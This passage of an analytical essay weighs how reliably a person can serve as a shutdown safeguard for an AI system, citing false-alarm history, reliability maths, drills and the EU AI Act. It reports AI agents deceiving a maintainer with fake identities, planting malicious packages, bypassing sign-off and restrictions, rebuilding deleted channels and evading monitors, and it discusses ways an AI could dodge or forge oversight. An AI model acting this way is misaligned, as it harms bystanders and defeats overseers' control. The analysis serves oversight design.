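Still, the officer knew what the alert meant and sent it within about two minutes, so knowing the stakes doesn't always cause hesitation. The agency had practised this drill for months, which may explain the quick response. Nobody else had to approve the message. In her Senate testimony, McGinnis (2018, *Hawaii False Missile Alert*) said that requiring a second officer's approval would have prevented the false alert, because only one officer had misunderstood.

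The agency's attempt to correct the mistake shows that knowing the purpose may not be enough. Everyone there understood the situation within minutes, but they had no procedure for withdrawing a false alert. Staff telephoned broadcasters and county agencies, and posted on social media at 8:20. At 8:27 they met to discuss which type of official message to send. The correction reached phones and televisions at 8:45, 38 minutes after the alert. An informed technician with a jammed breaker might likewise know what she had to achieve and still take half an hour to find a way to do it.

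Another difference from 1971 was that most broadcasters' equipment now passed alerts on automatically, as did the phone networks. McGinnis explained that neither system gave them any discretion to question an alert. People at the stations had stopped most of the 1971 false alert from reaching the public, but in 2018 the equipment relayed the false alert within seconds. It behaved much like an unwitting link who always obeys, which is useful when the signal is right but harmful when it is wrong.

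### Stanislav Petrov in 1983

Stanislav Petrov was on duty at a Soviet warning centre on 26 September 1983 when a satellite system reported that the United States had launched a missile, and then four more. He judged that the alarm was false. Investigators later found that sunlight reflecting off high clouds had triggered it.

His main reason was that he had learned to expect an all-out American attack, and five missiles seemed far too few. The system was also new, and he knew it had flaws. Physics Today's *Nuclear false alarm* adds that ground radar showed nothing unusual. But radar would have detected the missiles only some minutes later, and Peace Magazine's *Colonel Petrov's Good Judgment* reports that he decided in under five minutes, so the radar may have confirmed his judgement rather than prompted it.

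Petrov needed to know what the system was for, how it worked and how far to trust it before he could ask whether five missiles made sense. The Carnegie Council's *Seven Myths of Using the Term “Human on the Loop”* (2021) attributes his decision to his understanding of the limits of machine analysis. Petrov more modestly spoke of "a funny feeling in my gut", and in a 2013 interview he said he had never been sure that the alarm was false, according to *Stanislav Petrov*, an online biography.

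Petrov's case is a poor model for the technician in one important way, because her more serious mistake would be to wait. If Petrov had wrongly reported an attack, he might have helped to start a nuclear war. He knew this, so he had a reason to wait. An unnecessary shutdown by the technician would cost some money, but waiting could leave a dangerous system running. If she imitated Petrov and reasoned that the panel was old and had probably developed a fault, she would make the wrong choice.

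All three alarms were also false, so anyone who doubted them was bound to look wise afterwards. These cases can't show how often the same doubts would stop people from acting on a real alarm.

### Does ignorance prevent hesitation?

An employer could argue that the technician will act faster if she doesn't know what is at stake, because opening a breaker will seem like a small job. An informed technician might worry about shutting down an extremely valuable system because of one lamp, and about who would be blamed if it was a false alarm. She might call someone for confirmation, or decide that the AI system seems harmless and refuse.

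Some evidence suggests that informed people do hesitate. WGBH's *Stanislav Petrov, the man who saved the world, dies at 77* (2017) quotes Petrov as saying that he only had to pick up the telephone to reach his commanders, "but I couldn't move". He told another interviewer that he and his colleagues had been in shock for 15 seconds. Staff at the New York stations delayed partly because they were thinking about the chaos a false alarm would cause. Petrov also had reason to fear blame, since investigators later examined his conduct and, he believed, tried to make him a scapegoat.

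None of these cases includes uninformed people for comparison, so they establish only half of the argument. The Hawaii officer is a counterexample to that half, though perhaps not a typical one.

HEART's estimates give an idea of how much hesitation would cancel out the benefit of knowing. For a familiar demand, the estimated error rate is 0.6% for the informed technician and about 3% for the uninformed one. The informed technician would therefore do worse only if she refused, or waited too long, on more than about 2% of the demands she would otherwise have handled correctly. For an unfamiliar demand, the error rates are about 5% and 26%, and the threshold rises to about 22%. A refusal rate of 2% is easy to imagine, but 22% seems high for someone who has practised the action and knows that her employer would rather have an unnecessary shutdown than a missed one.

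How much a delay matters also depends on how quickly someone must cut the power. If the AI system could do serious harm within two minutes, a telephone call to confirm the order could be as bad as a refusal. If there are several hours to spare, a five-minute call adds almost no risk and might prevent a mistake.

Ignorance also removes hesitation only if the cover story makes the action look minor. Under the cooling story, cutting off a whole row of machines seems a drastic response to a warm pump. If her sheet said instead that an amber lamp meant the machines in that row had finished their work and were wasting electricity, she would probably open the breaker without hesitating, but she would also see no harm in leaving it until after her break.

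## Could an AI system deceive an uninformed person, or avoid them altogether?

An AI system could probably deceive an uninformed person or avoid them, and avoiding them may often be easier. In July 2026, Anthropic's model Mythos 5 tried to deceive the maintainer of an open-source project and failed. In a separate test, the same model published a malicious package through a channel where no person reviewed it first, and the package ran on 15 real systems (Gooding, *UK Cyber Test*).

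A false message might persuade the night technician to leave the breaker closed, or the AI system might already be running on machines that her breaker doesn't control.

### The attempt on an open-source project

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models, measured how well seven models could break into a simulated computer network. AISI's *Incident Report* describes 122 runs of this test. In 10 of them, AI agents took a total of 19 actions against real people or organisations outside the test. Mythos 5 took 17 of these actions and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) adds that the Mythos 5 actions came from nine of that model's 43 runs.

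The most serious run lasted 34.5 hours, according to Gooding. The agent wrongly concluded that it could get into the simulated network through a real open-source project unrelated to the test. It proposed a change containing malicious code to the project, and created fake identities to press the maintainer to accept it.

A student in Texas, Sinan Can Demir, spotted the malicious code and warned the maintainer. SC Media's *Student thwarted real-world supply chain attack by rogue Mythos 5 agent* relays his account to Reuters. The agent argued with him under one name and, under another, posed as an ordinary user who had reviewed the change and thought it helpful. Demir didn't know he was arguing with an AI agent, and the replies from the two accounts made him doubt his conclusion. He then ran the code in an isolated environment, used Anthropic's Claude to help evaluate it, and confirmed that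 it was malicious. The maintainer refused the change for that reason.

AISI found no evidence that the agents' actions had caused real-world harm.

### Knowing the purpose without knowing about the AI

Demir did not know that an AI system was involved, and the maintainer probably didn't either, since the agent posed as human contributors. But both knew what code review is for, so they lacked only one of the kinds of knowledge the night technician lacks. Hugging Face's staff were in a similar position when they repelled OpenAI's agents without knowing where the attack came from.

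The maintainers didn't need to know about the AI, because malicious code is dangerous whoever wrote it. But a maintainer who thought that reviewing changes was only a way to keep the code tidy would probably have accepted the agent's proposal, which according to Gooding looked like a legitimate repair. The incident suggests that people can resist deception without knowing about the AI, but not that they can do so without knowing the purpose of their job.

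Demir knew the purpose, but he still began to waver when two apparently separate people disagreed with him. He settled the matter by testing the code instead of weighing the comments. The agent could invent any number of satisfied users, but their praise didn't change what the code did.

The second false identity also imitated an independent check. If there were two technicians, the AI system could forge a message from the first to prime the second in the same way. The separate power meter suggested earlier would guard against this only if the AI system couldn't alter the meter's reading.

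The project was also lucky, because nobody had appointed Demir to check the change, so he was not part of any planned safety chain. AISI concluded that in several cases "the margin between failure and success was narrow" and depended on human vigilance rather than a technical barrier. Gooding adds that the agent sent five file transfers under invented names, and that AISI couldn't establish whether the recipients opened them.

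A single refusal is compatible with almost any failure rate. An agent can also try the same attack on many projects. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 50 maintainers each have a 3% chance of accepting a malicious change, independently of one another. The chance that at least one accepts is 1 − 0.97⁵⁰, or about 78%. So a maintainer who is reliable enough for one project may not be reliable enough to protect everyone who uses open-source software.

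### How far the test conditions explain the behaviour

To measure the most the models could do, AISI had given the agents internet access and switched off the filters that normally block misuse of the models for cyberattacks, so the conditions differed from those of public use. AISI also hadn't told the agents to leave real people alone. In some runs, a mistake in the instructions led the agent to believe it could solve the task only by going beyond the intended limits. But some agents went beyond those limits even when they had everything they needed to solve the task as intended.

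Outside experts disagreed about what to conclude from the incident. In Scientific American's *AI agents went rogue again*, the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell said, "You ask an AI system to hack, and it hacks." She thinks calling the agents rogue obscures the human decisions behind the incident, and she worries more about people who deliberately give capable agents the means to do harm. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs Apollo Research, took the incident more seriously. He pointed out that agents from several developers had repeatedly chosen unauthorised routes, although their developers had a strong financial interest in preventing it.

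AISI's follow-up investigation gives some support to Hobbhahn. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, tested whether Mythos 5 attacked because it thought the maintainer was part of the exercise. During the original run, it had referred to the people it was targeting as "personas". The researchers took the model's summary of its work from just before it submitted the malicious change, added statements that the maintainer was a real person unconnected with the test, and let the model continue in a simulation with no internet access.

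After about four such additions, Mythos 5 usually answered correctly, when asked directly, that the attack would harm a real person and was out of bounds. But while working on the task, it still attacked in every sample, even with 16 additions. When the researchers also inserted a section headed "DO NOT ATTACK", it attacked in 3 of 25 samples. Six of the seven models in this comparison frequently attacked in circumstances where, if asked, they answered that attacking would harm real people.

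Some models may have suspected that these were simulations, and the researchers left GPT-6 Astra out of the comparison for this reason. They also think Opus 5.5, the one model that did better, may have held back partly because it realised it might be in a test. The results are therefore a poor guide to how often a model would attack in ordinary use, but they count against the idea that Mythos 5 simply lacked the information that its target was real.

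The follow-up also raises a difficulty for automated monitoring, because Mythos 5 often justified its actions with bad arguments. For instance, it found a file of instructions for an AI coding assistant in the project and inferred that the maintainer was an AI, although many human programmers use such assistants. After an earlier incident, Anthropic had concluded that one of its monitors would probably have missed the behaviour, because the model's reasoning would have made it look acceptable. Demir and the maintainer judged the code without seeing the model's reasoning, so it couldn't mislead them. A person at the point of action may therefore catch something a monitor misses, even if the person knows much less about the AI system.

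AISI planned an independent review by METR, which evaluates AI models and investigates incidents, but was still sharing the transcripts when Järviniemi and colleagues reported their results. The main analyses so far therefore come from AISI, which ran the test, and Anthropic, which built the model.

### How easily can people be persuaded?

Experiments on persuasion suggest that we should not assume the maintainer's refusal is typical. In a 2025 experiment, Schoenegger and colleagues had people answer quiz questions for money while a persuader tried by text to steer them towards a particular answer. The persuader was either a person, who earned a bonus for succeeding, or the language model Claude 3.5 Sonnet. People chose a wrong answer about 46% of the time when the model argued for it and about 35% of the time when a person did.

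The model in that experiment is now old, and newer ones may well be more persuasive. But a quiz player who doesn't know an answer has little reason to resist advice, and loses only a small sum by being wrong. The technician has a written instruction, and an AI system would have to persuade her to depart from it. That is probably harder than persuading someone who is unsure to choose a particular answer.

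Phishing is a closer comparison, because a false message arrives during ordinary work. In a trial at UC San Diego Health, published in 2025, researchers sent simulated phishing emails to more than 19,500 employees over eight months. Trained staff had a failure rate only 1.7% lower than untrained staff. The content of the message mattered far more. Fewer than 2% of recipients clicked on a link to update a password, but about 31% clicked on one about a supposed change to the holiday policy.

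Nearly all of these employees presumably knew that phishing exists and why it is harmful. A general warning about deception therefore seems to add little protection when the false message looks like one the person expects. The technician expects messages about pumps and maintenance, so a notice telling her to ignore the amber lamp during work on the cooling system would fit her cover story.

Anthropic has also described simulations in which models steered a human coworker or coached a person acting on their behalf. These are evidence that a model may try to influence people, but they can't show how often real people would go along with it.

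### Does ignorance make deception easier?

An uninformed person has trouble telling whether a new instruction makes sense, as in the earlier examples of the bribe and the manager's phone call. The technician might check the sender's name on a message about the cooling work, but she has no reason to question the content.

An informed technician would know that following the message would disable a way of stopping an AI system, and that the AI system itself might have sent it. Her uninformed colleague may be careful about thieves and fraudsters, but wouldn't think to suspect an AI system running on the machines in the row.

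Besides leaving the technician with little to reveal, ignorance protects her from arguments about the AI system itself. If the system could talk to an informed technician, it might tell her that it is doing valuable medical research, that the shutdown signal is a mistake, or that it would suffer if she cut the power. These claims would mean little to someone who thinks she is looking after pumps. To use them, the system would first have to tell her the truth, which might make her suspicious.

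She may also follow a fixed rule more strictly than someone who feels able to judge the situation. If her sheet says that no message can ever cancel an amber lamp, an AI system gains nothing by inventing a good reason to ignore the lamp. An informed person might be more tempted to make an exception, because she understands enough to follow an argument that this case is different.

But a rule can protect an informed technician just as well, and may even work better for her because she knows why someone might try to talk her out of it. People also break rules whose purpose they don't know, as JCO's workers did at Tokaimura. On balance, ignorance probably makes deception easier whenever the false instruction fits the cover story. Ignorance may help against a system that relies on detailed arguments about AI, or one that is still looking for the safeguard. No experiment has compared informed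 and uninformed people in this situation, so this judgement rests on reasoning about the role and on evidence from rather different cases.

The numbers from human reliability analysis do not include deception. Suppose the technician fails by mistake on 3% of demands, and that false messages would persuade her to do nothing on 20% of the remaining demands. Her total failure rate is 0.03 + 0.97 × 0.20, or about 22%. The 20% is invented, but even at 5%, deception would account for more than half of her failures.

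### Coverage

Deception matters only if the dangerous event has to pass through the person. Coverage, written c, is the share of dangerous events that do. If p is the chance that the person fails on such an event, the share of all dangerous events that the person stops is:

protection = c × (1 − p)

Suppose that 80% of the ways the AI system could do serious harm, weighted by likelihood, depend on the row of machines that the technician can switch off. In the other 20%, the system is already running elsewhere or has done the damage before the lamp turns amber. If she fails 3% of the time when she is needed, she would prevent about 78% of cases (0.8 × 0.97). Even if she never failed, she could not prevent more than 80%.

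| Situation | Coverage (c) | Error rate (p) | Protection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uninformed, familiar demand | 0.8 | 0.03 | 0.78 |
| Informed, familiar demand | 0.8 | 0.006 | 0.80 |
| Uninformed, with half the ways round her closed | 0.9 | 0.03 | 0.87 |
| Uninformed, unfamiliar demand | 0.8 | 0.26 | 0.59 |
| Informed, unfamiliar demand | 0.8 | 0.054 | 0.76 |
| Uninformed, unfamiliar demand, half the ways round her closed | 0.9 | 0.26 | 0.67 |

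The error rates in the table are the earlier HEART estimates, and the coverage figures are invented. For a familiar demand, telling the technician the truth raises the share of dangerous events stopped by about two percentage points, and closing half the routes around her raises it by nearly ten. For an unfamiliar demand, telling her the truth adds about 16 points and closing half the routes adds about seven. With coverage of 0.8, more dangerous events get through by bypassing her than through her mistakes, unless she fails on more than a quarter of demands.

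An employer could easily overlook gaps in coverage because they are harder to see than error rates. A drill can show whether the technician opens the breaker, but not whether the AI system has a copy of itself in another building.

Coverage also depends on the AI system, not just the site. For equipment that breaks down at random, an engineer can list the possible faults and work out how many of them the technician would stop. But an AI system that is trying to keep running can look for faults she wouldn't stop. Suppose half of all dangerous events are accidents, with coverage of 0.95, and half are deliberate attempts by the system, with coverage of 0.65. Overall coverage is 0.8, as before. If a more capable system replaces it and finds more ways to avoid being stopped, coverage of deliberate attempts might fall to 0.2. Overall coverage would then drop to about 0.58 and protection to 0.56,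 even though the technician, the lamp and the breaker hadn't changed.

Making the technician more reliable could reduce coverage. If she failed 25% of the time, an AI system might not look for a way around her. If she failed only 3% of the time, and a route that avoided her worked 10% of the time, the system would have good reason to avoid her. Improving her reliability is still worthwhile, but it lowers the system's chance of success from 25% to 10%, not to 3% as her error rate alone would suggest.

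### Routes with nobody on them

The two incidents involving Mythos 5 show the difference that coverage makes. At the open-source project, the malicious change needed a person's approval. In the separate test, which Anthropic ran with a partner, nobody reviewed the package that the model put on a public registry, a site from which programmers and their tools download software. Gooding reports that a security company's automated scanner was among the systems that installed the package, and that the package took credentials from the scanner before the registry removed it.

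According to Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026), the test environment was connected to the internet only because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and its partner. People involved believed that the models could not reach the outside world at all.

AISI's test included a similar case. Gooding describes how code from one run executed automatically in at least 53 isolated environments belonging to GitHub, which hosts many open-source projects. The code did not break out, so isolation contained the damage where no person was present. Elsewhere in the same incident, a human reviewer provided the protection.

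An agent may also bypass people its actions are supposed to go through. Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf*, analysed 695 reported incidents involving AI agents. In one, Amazon's coding agent Kiro was supposed to fix a bug. It had inherited an engineer's elevated access, so it could make a change without the two-person sign-off the company required. The change took an Amazon cloud service in mainland China offline for about 13 hours. Even excellent reviewers could not have caught the problem, because the change bypassed them.

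Kiro had permission that the designers of the sign-off rule had apparently not allowed for, so it did not need to deceive anybody. Wang and colleagues argue more generally that what people can notice, stop or undo depends on how an organisation sets up the agent, as well as on the model. Their collection can't be used to estimate coverage, though, because it includes only cases where something went wrong and leaves out those where a reviewer stopped the agent and nobody reported it.

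### Working around restrictions

Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes less dramatic cases, which may be more typical of how agents get past safeguards. The company grouped them into four kinds, in which Claude exploited a basic software flaw to run commands on a server, submitted sensitive forms on real websites, reached data that was supposed to require payment or special access, or got around limits on its own browsing tool. Some of the websites belonged to US government agencies. Anthropic said the cases it had found had minimal real-world impact and were much less severe than the security incidents it had disclosed earlier in the year.

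Most of this behaviour was what the company calls "persistence". Fortune's *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) quotes the company as saying that Claude "works around a restriction instead of stopping" when it can't complete a task as given. Persistence is enough to reduce coverage, even if the system isn't trying to escape human control, because an agent that tries another route whenever it is blocked will tend to find the routes that nobody is watching.

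The best-known case involved the police in Philadelphia. On 18 July 2026, a smaller model, Claude Haiku 4.5, was making up example tasks on randomly chosen web pages and carrying them out. It filled in a form on a police website about unsolved murders, suggesting it might have information about one of them. Fortune reports that the police learned of this only when Anthropic told them in October. They then found the tip in the website's records, where it had been marked as spam and never forwarded to them.

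Whoever or whatever marked the tip as spam presumably didn't know that an AI model had written it. As with the malicious code, that knowledge wasn't necessary, because the tip was worthless regardless of who sent it. But a false tip with more convincing detail might have reached a detective, who would have had no reason to suspect an AI. The filter also stopped the tip without alerting anyone to the wider problem, and the police were unaware of the event for more than 11 weeks. Similarly, an unwitting technician who opened the breaker and recorded a cooling fault would stop the AI system but might send the investigators to the pumps.

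*Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* (Southern, 2026) reports that Anthropic cut off live web access for its internal evaluations and said it was changing how it trains its models. Neither measure depends on making people more vigilant. AISI also tightened its controls on internet access and began introducing monitoring that can block actions during a test. Its existing security monitoring had detected unusual network traffic on 28 July, and staff contained the incident within about an hour, but by then the unsanctioned activity had been going on for up to three days.

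Ciaran Martin, the first head of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, told Scientific American that the recent incidents had different causes, but that in all of them nobody was monitoring the agents. The same article reports that after OpenAI deleted the message board its agents had set up in the shared repository, the agents rebuilt it by another method. Closing one route therefore helps only until the agents find another, so people have to keep monitoring them.

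### Hiring someone else

An AI system in a data centre can't open doors or move cables, so it needs people for some physical actions. Those people may not have to be staff if the system can hire others. Mehta and Deshkumar (2026), in *Security Risks of AI Agents Hiring Humans*, studied RentAHuman.ai, a marketplace that opened in February 2026 so that AI agents could pay people to do things for them.

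They collected all 303 tasks publicly visible on 20 February. Posters had submitted 99 of these, about a third, through channels designed for software rather than the website. This doesn't prove that an AI wrote them, since a person can use the same channels. But some posting patterns do suggest automation. One account posted 20 tasks, typically less than half a minute apart. The true share of automated tasks could be higher, because software can operate an ordinary web browser.

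Workers see a description of the task but not the reason for it, and they can't tell who is hiring them. The marketplace labelled the poster as human for 300 of the 303 tasks, including all 99 that came through the software channels. The typical price was $25 per worker. Two researchers independently judged which tasks were abusive, and found examples such as creating accounts in bulk and standing in for someone else at job interviews. One automated system repeatedly hired people to telephone an organisation and report what they learned, apparently for a program to process.

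The night technician unknowingly helps to stop a hazard, but these workers may unknowingly help to cause one. Their ignorance keeps them from recognising a harmful job, just as hers keeps her from recognising a suspicious instruction. *The AI Criminal Mastermind* (2026) argues that an agent gains the physical abilities of whoever it hires, and that responsibility becomes diffuse when a person gives a task to an agent and the agent passes part of it to a hired worker.

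It is less clear how often such hiring succeeds. Mehta and Deshkumar report that 97% of the tasks were at least partly filled, but they also list more than half as still open and fewer than 1% of the available places as filled. The lower figure may miss some completed work. One of the researchers did a harmless task as part of applying for it, but the poster never accepted the application or paid. The study also covers the marketplace's first two weeks, when many posters may have been trying it out.

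The danger to the data centre is limited because a stranger still has to get into the building. More than nine in ten of the tasks in the study could be done remotely, and nothing in the study involved interfering with a safeguard. The more plausible worry is someone who already has access, such as a contractor who accepts a small job with an ordinary explanation. That person could undo the technician's correct action by restoring power to the row an hour after she cut it.

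The marketplace could prevent some misuse by screening tasks. Seven simple rules, covering things like requests to create accounts, would have flagged 52 of the 303 tasks, with one false alarm. But Mehta and Deshkumar tested the rules on the same tasks they had used to learn what abuse looked like, and they acknowledge that a careful poster could reword a request to get past the rules. A contractor who knew why the row had to stay off would be more likely to notice something wrong with the job.

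## How can such a role be tested, and how much should the person be told?

An employer can test the night technician by turning the lamp amber when nothing is wrong and seeing whether she opens the breaker. Such tests expose bad habits well, but no practical number of them could show that she almost never makes a mistake. Her results will also depend on what she knows. Telling her only that the round is a safety step, and giving her a number to call if anything looks odd, would probably prevent many of her likely failures while revealing little. Telling her about the AI system would prevent more, and without that knowledge she probably couldn't count as a human overseer under EU law.

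### Fake threats at airport security

Airports run seeded tests on a large scale. In threat image projection, an X-ray machine adds a stored picture of a bomb, gun or knife to the image of a real passenger's bag. A screener watching the images who sees something suspicious presses a button, and the machine immediately shows whether the threat was fake. If it was, the screener examines the bag again with the fake image removed. Airports typically add fake threats to between 1% and 4% of bags, partly to measure performance and partly to counter the prevalence effect.

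In *Reliability and validity of threat image projection data*, Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues analysed how 728 screeners at one European airport responded to about 1.2 million fake threats over four years. They compared these responses with the results of 1,184 covert tests, in which people tried to carry real prohibited items through security. Each standard deviation increase in a screener's score on fake threats was associated with about 1.5 times the odds of passing a covert test. Seeded tests therefore measure a skill that matters. But screeners caught only 79% of the items in covert tests, a smaller share than of the fake threats.

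It is less clear that fake threats make screeners better at finding real ones. Scores rose over the four years, but that may be because of experience, training, better hiring or having seen the same pictures before. The study had no comparison group working without fake threats. In the laboratory experiments by Becker and colleagues, extra targets mostly helped people find similar targets, so the benefit may depend on how closely the fakes resemble real threats.

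Many of the projected threats don't look very real. In *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?* (2022), 51 screeners rated 600 images from their own airport and judged that 34% contained a visible flaw, such as a weapon passing through the heel of a shoe, or an implausible scene, such as a gun lying on top of a small purse. The share was 65% for threats the machine had added to loose items in a tray and 8% for those it had added to a bag. A screener who learns to spot bad projections could score well without getting better at finding bombs.

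### What a clean record proves

Suppose the technician passes every drill. If her true error rate is p and the drills are independent, the chance of n successes in a row is (1 − p)ⁿ. The usual 95% upper bound is the error rate at which a clean record would still occur 5% of the time:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

*Statistical design considerations for pilot studies* gives this exact formula for medical trials in which no patient has been harmed. The natural logarithm of 0.05 is close to −3, so the answer is approximately 3/n. In *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995) recommend this shortcut to surgeons who have not yet seen a particular complication, as long as n is above 30.

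| Clean drills in a row | Error rate could still be as high as | Time needed at one drill a month |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 6% | 4 years |
| 100 | 3% | 8 years |
| 500 | 0.6% | 42 years |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 250 years |

A hundred clean drills therefore show only that she fails less than about 3% of the time, which is roughly HEART's estimate for an uninformed technician facing a familiar demand. Showing that she matches its estimate for an informed technician would take 500 clean drills. One failure in 100 drills would raise the upper bound on her failure rate to about 4.7%.

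Sharing the drills among several people weakens the evidence about each of them. If six technicians split 100 clean drills, each has about 17, and the exact formula gives an upper bound of 16% on each one's failure rate. The 3% bound applies only to their average, so one poor technician could go unnoticed among five excellent ones.

Twenty drills can't establish a low error rate, but they are worth running because they are much better at exposing habits. A technician who skips one round in ten and fails 3% of the others would miss about 13% of unannounced drills and have only a 7% chance of passing 20 in a row. A technician who never skips a round but fails 3% of the time would have a 54% chance.

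An employer should not treat the upper bound as an estimate of her error rate. *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* warns that using such bounds to be cautious can backfire in later calculations. Suppose an informed technician has passed 50 drills and an uninformed one has passed 100. Their bounds are 6% and 3%. An employer who used these as estimates would conclude that the uninformed technician was twice as reliable, although the bounds differ only because she took more drills.

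The same article instead recommends starting with an estimate based on what is already known, then updating it. Suppose the employer's initial estimate of the failure rate is 3%, held with about as much confidence as if it came from one failure in 33 drills. After 100 drills without a failure, the combined record is one failure in 133, or about 0.75%. This figure depends on the initial estimate, which the employer would have to defend, but calculating it doesn't require assuming that nobody knew anything beforehand.

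### Why real demands may go worse

All these figures hold only if a drill resembles a real demand. The technician may recognise drills because they always fall on the first Monday of the month, or because her supervisor is waiting in the corridor. Her employer may also avoid holding drills on short-staffed nights, when she is most likely to fail.

Drills also make the demand familiar. HEART's estimate for the uninformed technician falls from 26% to 3% if an amber lamp is no longer new to her. This benefit depends on the real lamp behaving like the one in the drills. Even a hundred drills with a steady amber lamp and a working breaker would show little about what she would do if the breaker jammed or a manager telephoned. Buser and colleagues recommend keeping covert tests alongside projected images, partly because covert tests cover other work, such as searching bags by hand. The technician's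 employer could similarly have someone ring her and ask her to leave the row running.

Frequent drills could lead her to assume that every amber lamp is a drill. With one drill a month and a real demand every five years, 60 of every 61 amber lamps would be drills, and she might start ignoring them, like the broadcasters who ignored the 1971 alert. Her employer can reduce this risk by waiting until she has opened the breaker to tell her it was a drill. If each drill cuts the power, 100 drills would cost $2 million at the earlier figure of $20,000 per unnecessary shutdown. Drills with a dummy breaker would be cheaper but wouldn't show whether the real one works.

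Thorough testing also makes a cover story hard to maintain. A technician who sees her employer spending this much to test a pump alarm may well wonder what the alarm is for.

Between drills, the employer should compare her log with the door records. Someone who knows the breaker's purpose should also review any local changes to the procedure, such as a new hour for the round or a line missing from a retyped instruction sheet. That person should watch her do the round rather than ask her whether she follows the sheet. They should also occasionally trigger a failed shutdown command to check that the lamp turns amber, since a drill that starts at the lamp doesn't test the steps that lead up to it.

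### Four levels of disclosure

The comparison below is original analysis. No experiment has compared these four levels, and the judgements rest on evidence from other kinds of work.

| What the technician learns | Failures it mainly reduces | What a leak would reveal |
|---|---|---|
| Only the instruction | None | Almost nothing |
| "This is a safety step. Never skip it. If unsure, call this number." | Skipped rounds and bad guesses in odd situations | That the breaker matters to somebody |
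| The breaker stops an AI system that has failed to shut down, and missing a shutdown could be disastrous | Misjudged risk, poor improvisation and acceptance of plausible excuses | That the site runs such a system, and which breaker stops it |
| Full detail of the wiring, the shutdown software and the other safeguards | Trust in a faulty lamp | A plan of the defences |

Telling her nothing protects the secret best, but it leaves every weakness in place. It is reasonable only if other safeguards are good enough that her failure would hardly matter, and in that case her round may be unnecessary.

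Adding one line of text that calls the round a safety step would be a large improvement. HEART gives a rough estimate of its size. If the line cut the proportion for misjudged risk from 0.8 to 0.4 and removed the penalty for meaningless work, her error probability on a familiar demand would fall from 2.9% to 1.3%. The figure for an informed technician is 0.6%, so the line would deliver about two-thirds of the benefit of telling her everything relevant. If it cut the proportion only to 0.6 but still removed the penalty, it would deliver about half. These proportions are guesses, and staff who see "safety" on every notice in the building may stop reading it.

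The telephone number matters most when something happens that the sheet doesn't cover, because it lets her ask someone else. But the person who answers must know what the breaker is for. The workers at Tokaimura also asked an expert, and he approved the method that killed two of them. Someone has to be awake to answer at 02:00, and the AI system must have no access to the line, or it could answer the call itself. For the same reason, the number should be on a plate fixed to the panel rather than in an email.

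This level also has the advantage that what she is told is true, so if she later discovers what the breaker does, she will learn that her employer withheld something but didn't lie to her. However, calling the task a safety step without explaining why may make her more curious than a dull story about pumps would.

Explaining the hazard gives her a correct goal, which she needs if the breaker jams or a manager asks her to wait. The explanation should include the most important limits, such as how long an amber lamp can safely go unseen, because a partial explanation misled the operators at Chernobyl. It should also say plainly that her employer prefers an unnecessary shutdown to a missed one, because knowing the hazard might otherwise make her hesitate.

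Telling the person about her role also makes her a more useful source for an attacker. In *Secure Human Oversight of AI*, Ditz, Lazar and colleagues (2025) treat overseers as part of a system's attack surface, the set of points at which someone could attack it. They warn that attackers might bribe or threaten overseers, and that a compromised AI agent might itself try to evade oversight. In their model, superiors send instructions to the overseer, so an attacker could impersonate a superior. But they also accept Sterz and colleagues' conditions for effective oversight, which include adequate knowledge. The protections they discuss include training, audits and simulated attacks, which are easier to run with someone who knows there is something to protect.

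Most of the full detail would not help her. She doesn't need to know the layout of the shutdown software or the location of other safeguards, and both would be useful to a saboteur. But it would help her to know how her own equipment can mislead her, as in the earlier case where the lamp was green but the machines were noisy.

The best default is probably to tell the person about the hazard and the ways the lamp can fail, and to withhold the rest. If an employer has a strong reason for secrecy, giving her the safety notice and telephone number is a reasonable minimum. An employer who can't disclose even that much should look for a safeguard that doesn't depend on her.

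### A device that needs no human action

An automatic switch could open the breaker as soon as the software shutdown fails. Nobody could bribe it or persuade it that the pumps were to blame. If it failed once in 1,000 demands (an invented but plausible figure), it would be far more reliable than either technician.

An automatic switch's weakness is the signal it depends on, so a person beside it is most useful when she has information the switch lacks. Suppose the sensor that detects a failed shutdown misses one demand in 500. The switch would then leave the power on about once in 330 demands. Adding an uninformed technician whose lamp uses the same sensor would reduce this only to about once in 490, because her lamp would be green whenever the sensor failed. If she instead read a separate power meter, and her failures were independent of the switch's, both would fail together about once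 in 11,500 demands.

A switch also can't adapt to changes its designer didn't foresee, and it will sometimes cut the power when nothing is wrong. After the third false shutdown in a year, a maintenance worker might wire around it, much as nurses muted their alarms. If nobody had told that worker what the switch was for, the worker would be an unwitting link, like the person the switch replaced.

Another design keeps the power on only if an informed engineer renews permission every 24 hours, so forgetting causes an unnecessary shutdown instead of a missed one. This can lead to expensive shutdowns when the engineer is ill, and the AI system might learn to forge the renewal. But the design doesn't require anyone to notice a rare signal after years without one.

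### What the EU AI Act requires

The European Commission's *Article 14*, the main rule on human oversight, requires companies that develop high-risk AI systems to design them so that people can oversee them effectively. These people must be able, "as appropriate and proportionate", to understand the system's capacities and limitations, monitor it and interpret its output correctly. They must also be able to override it, stop it with a button or similar procedure, and remain aware of the tendency to rely on it too much.

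The European Commission's *Article 26* requires deployers, the organisations that use these systems, to assign oversight to people with "the necessary competence, training and authority" and to support them in it. Deployers must also keep any automatic system logs they control for at least six months.

Neither duty applies yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed both articles from August 2026 without changing their wording. They will apply from 2 December 2027 to systems that are high-risk because of a use listed in the Act's Annex III. The National Law Review gives employment, education, credit assessment, law enforcement and critical infrastructure as examples. For AI in products covered by the safety laws in Annex I, such as medical devices, the date is 2 August 2028. By August 2027 the Commission must also specify where equivalent product laws allow it to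 limit certain requirements, possibly including those in Article 14.

Systems already on the market before the relevant date are generally exempt unless their design changes significantly, though those intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030. Being powerful does not by itself make an AI system high-risk. Articles 14 and 26 would probably cover the technician's row if it ran a safety component of an electricity grid, but probably not if it ran a general-purpose model for a company's own research.

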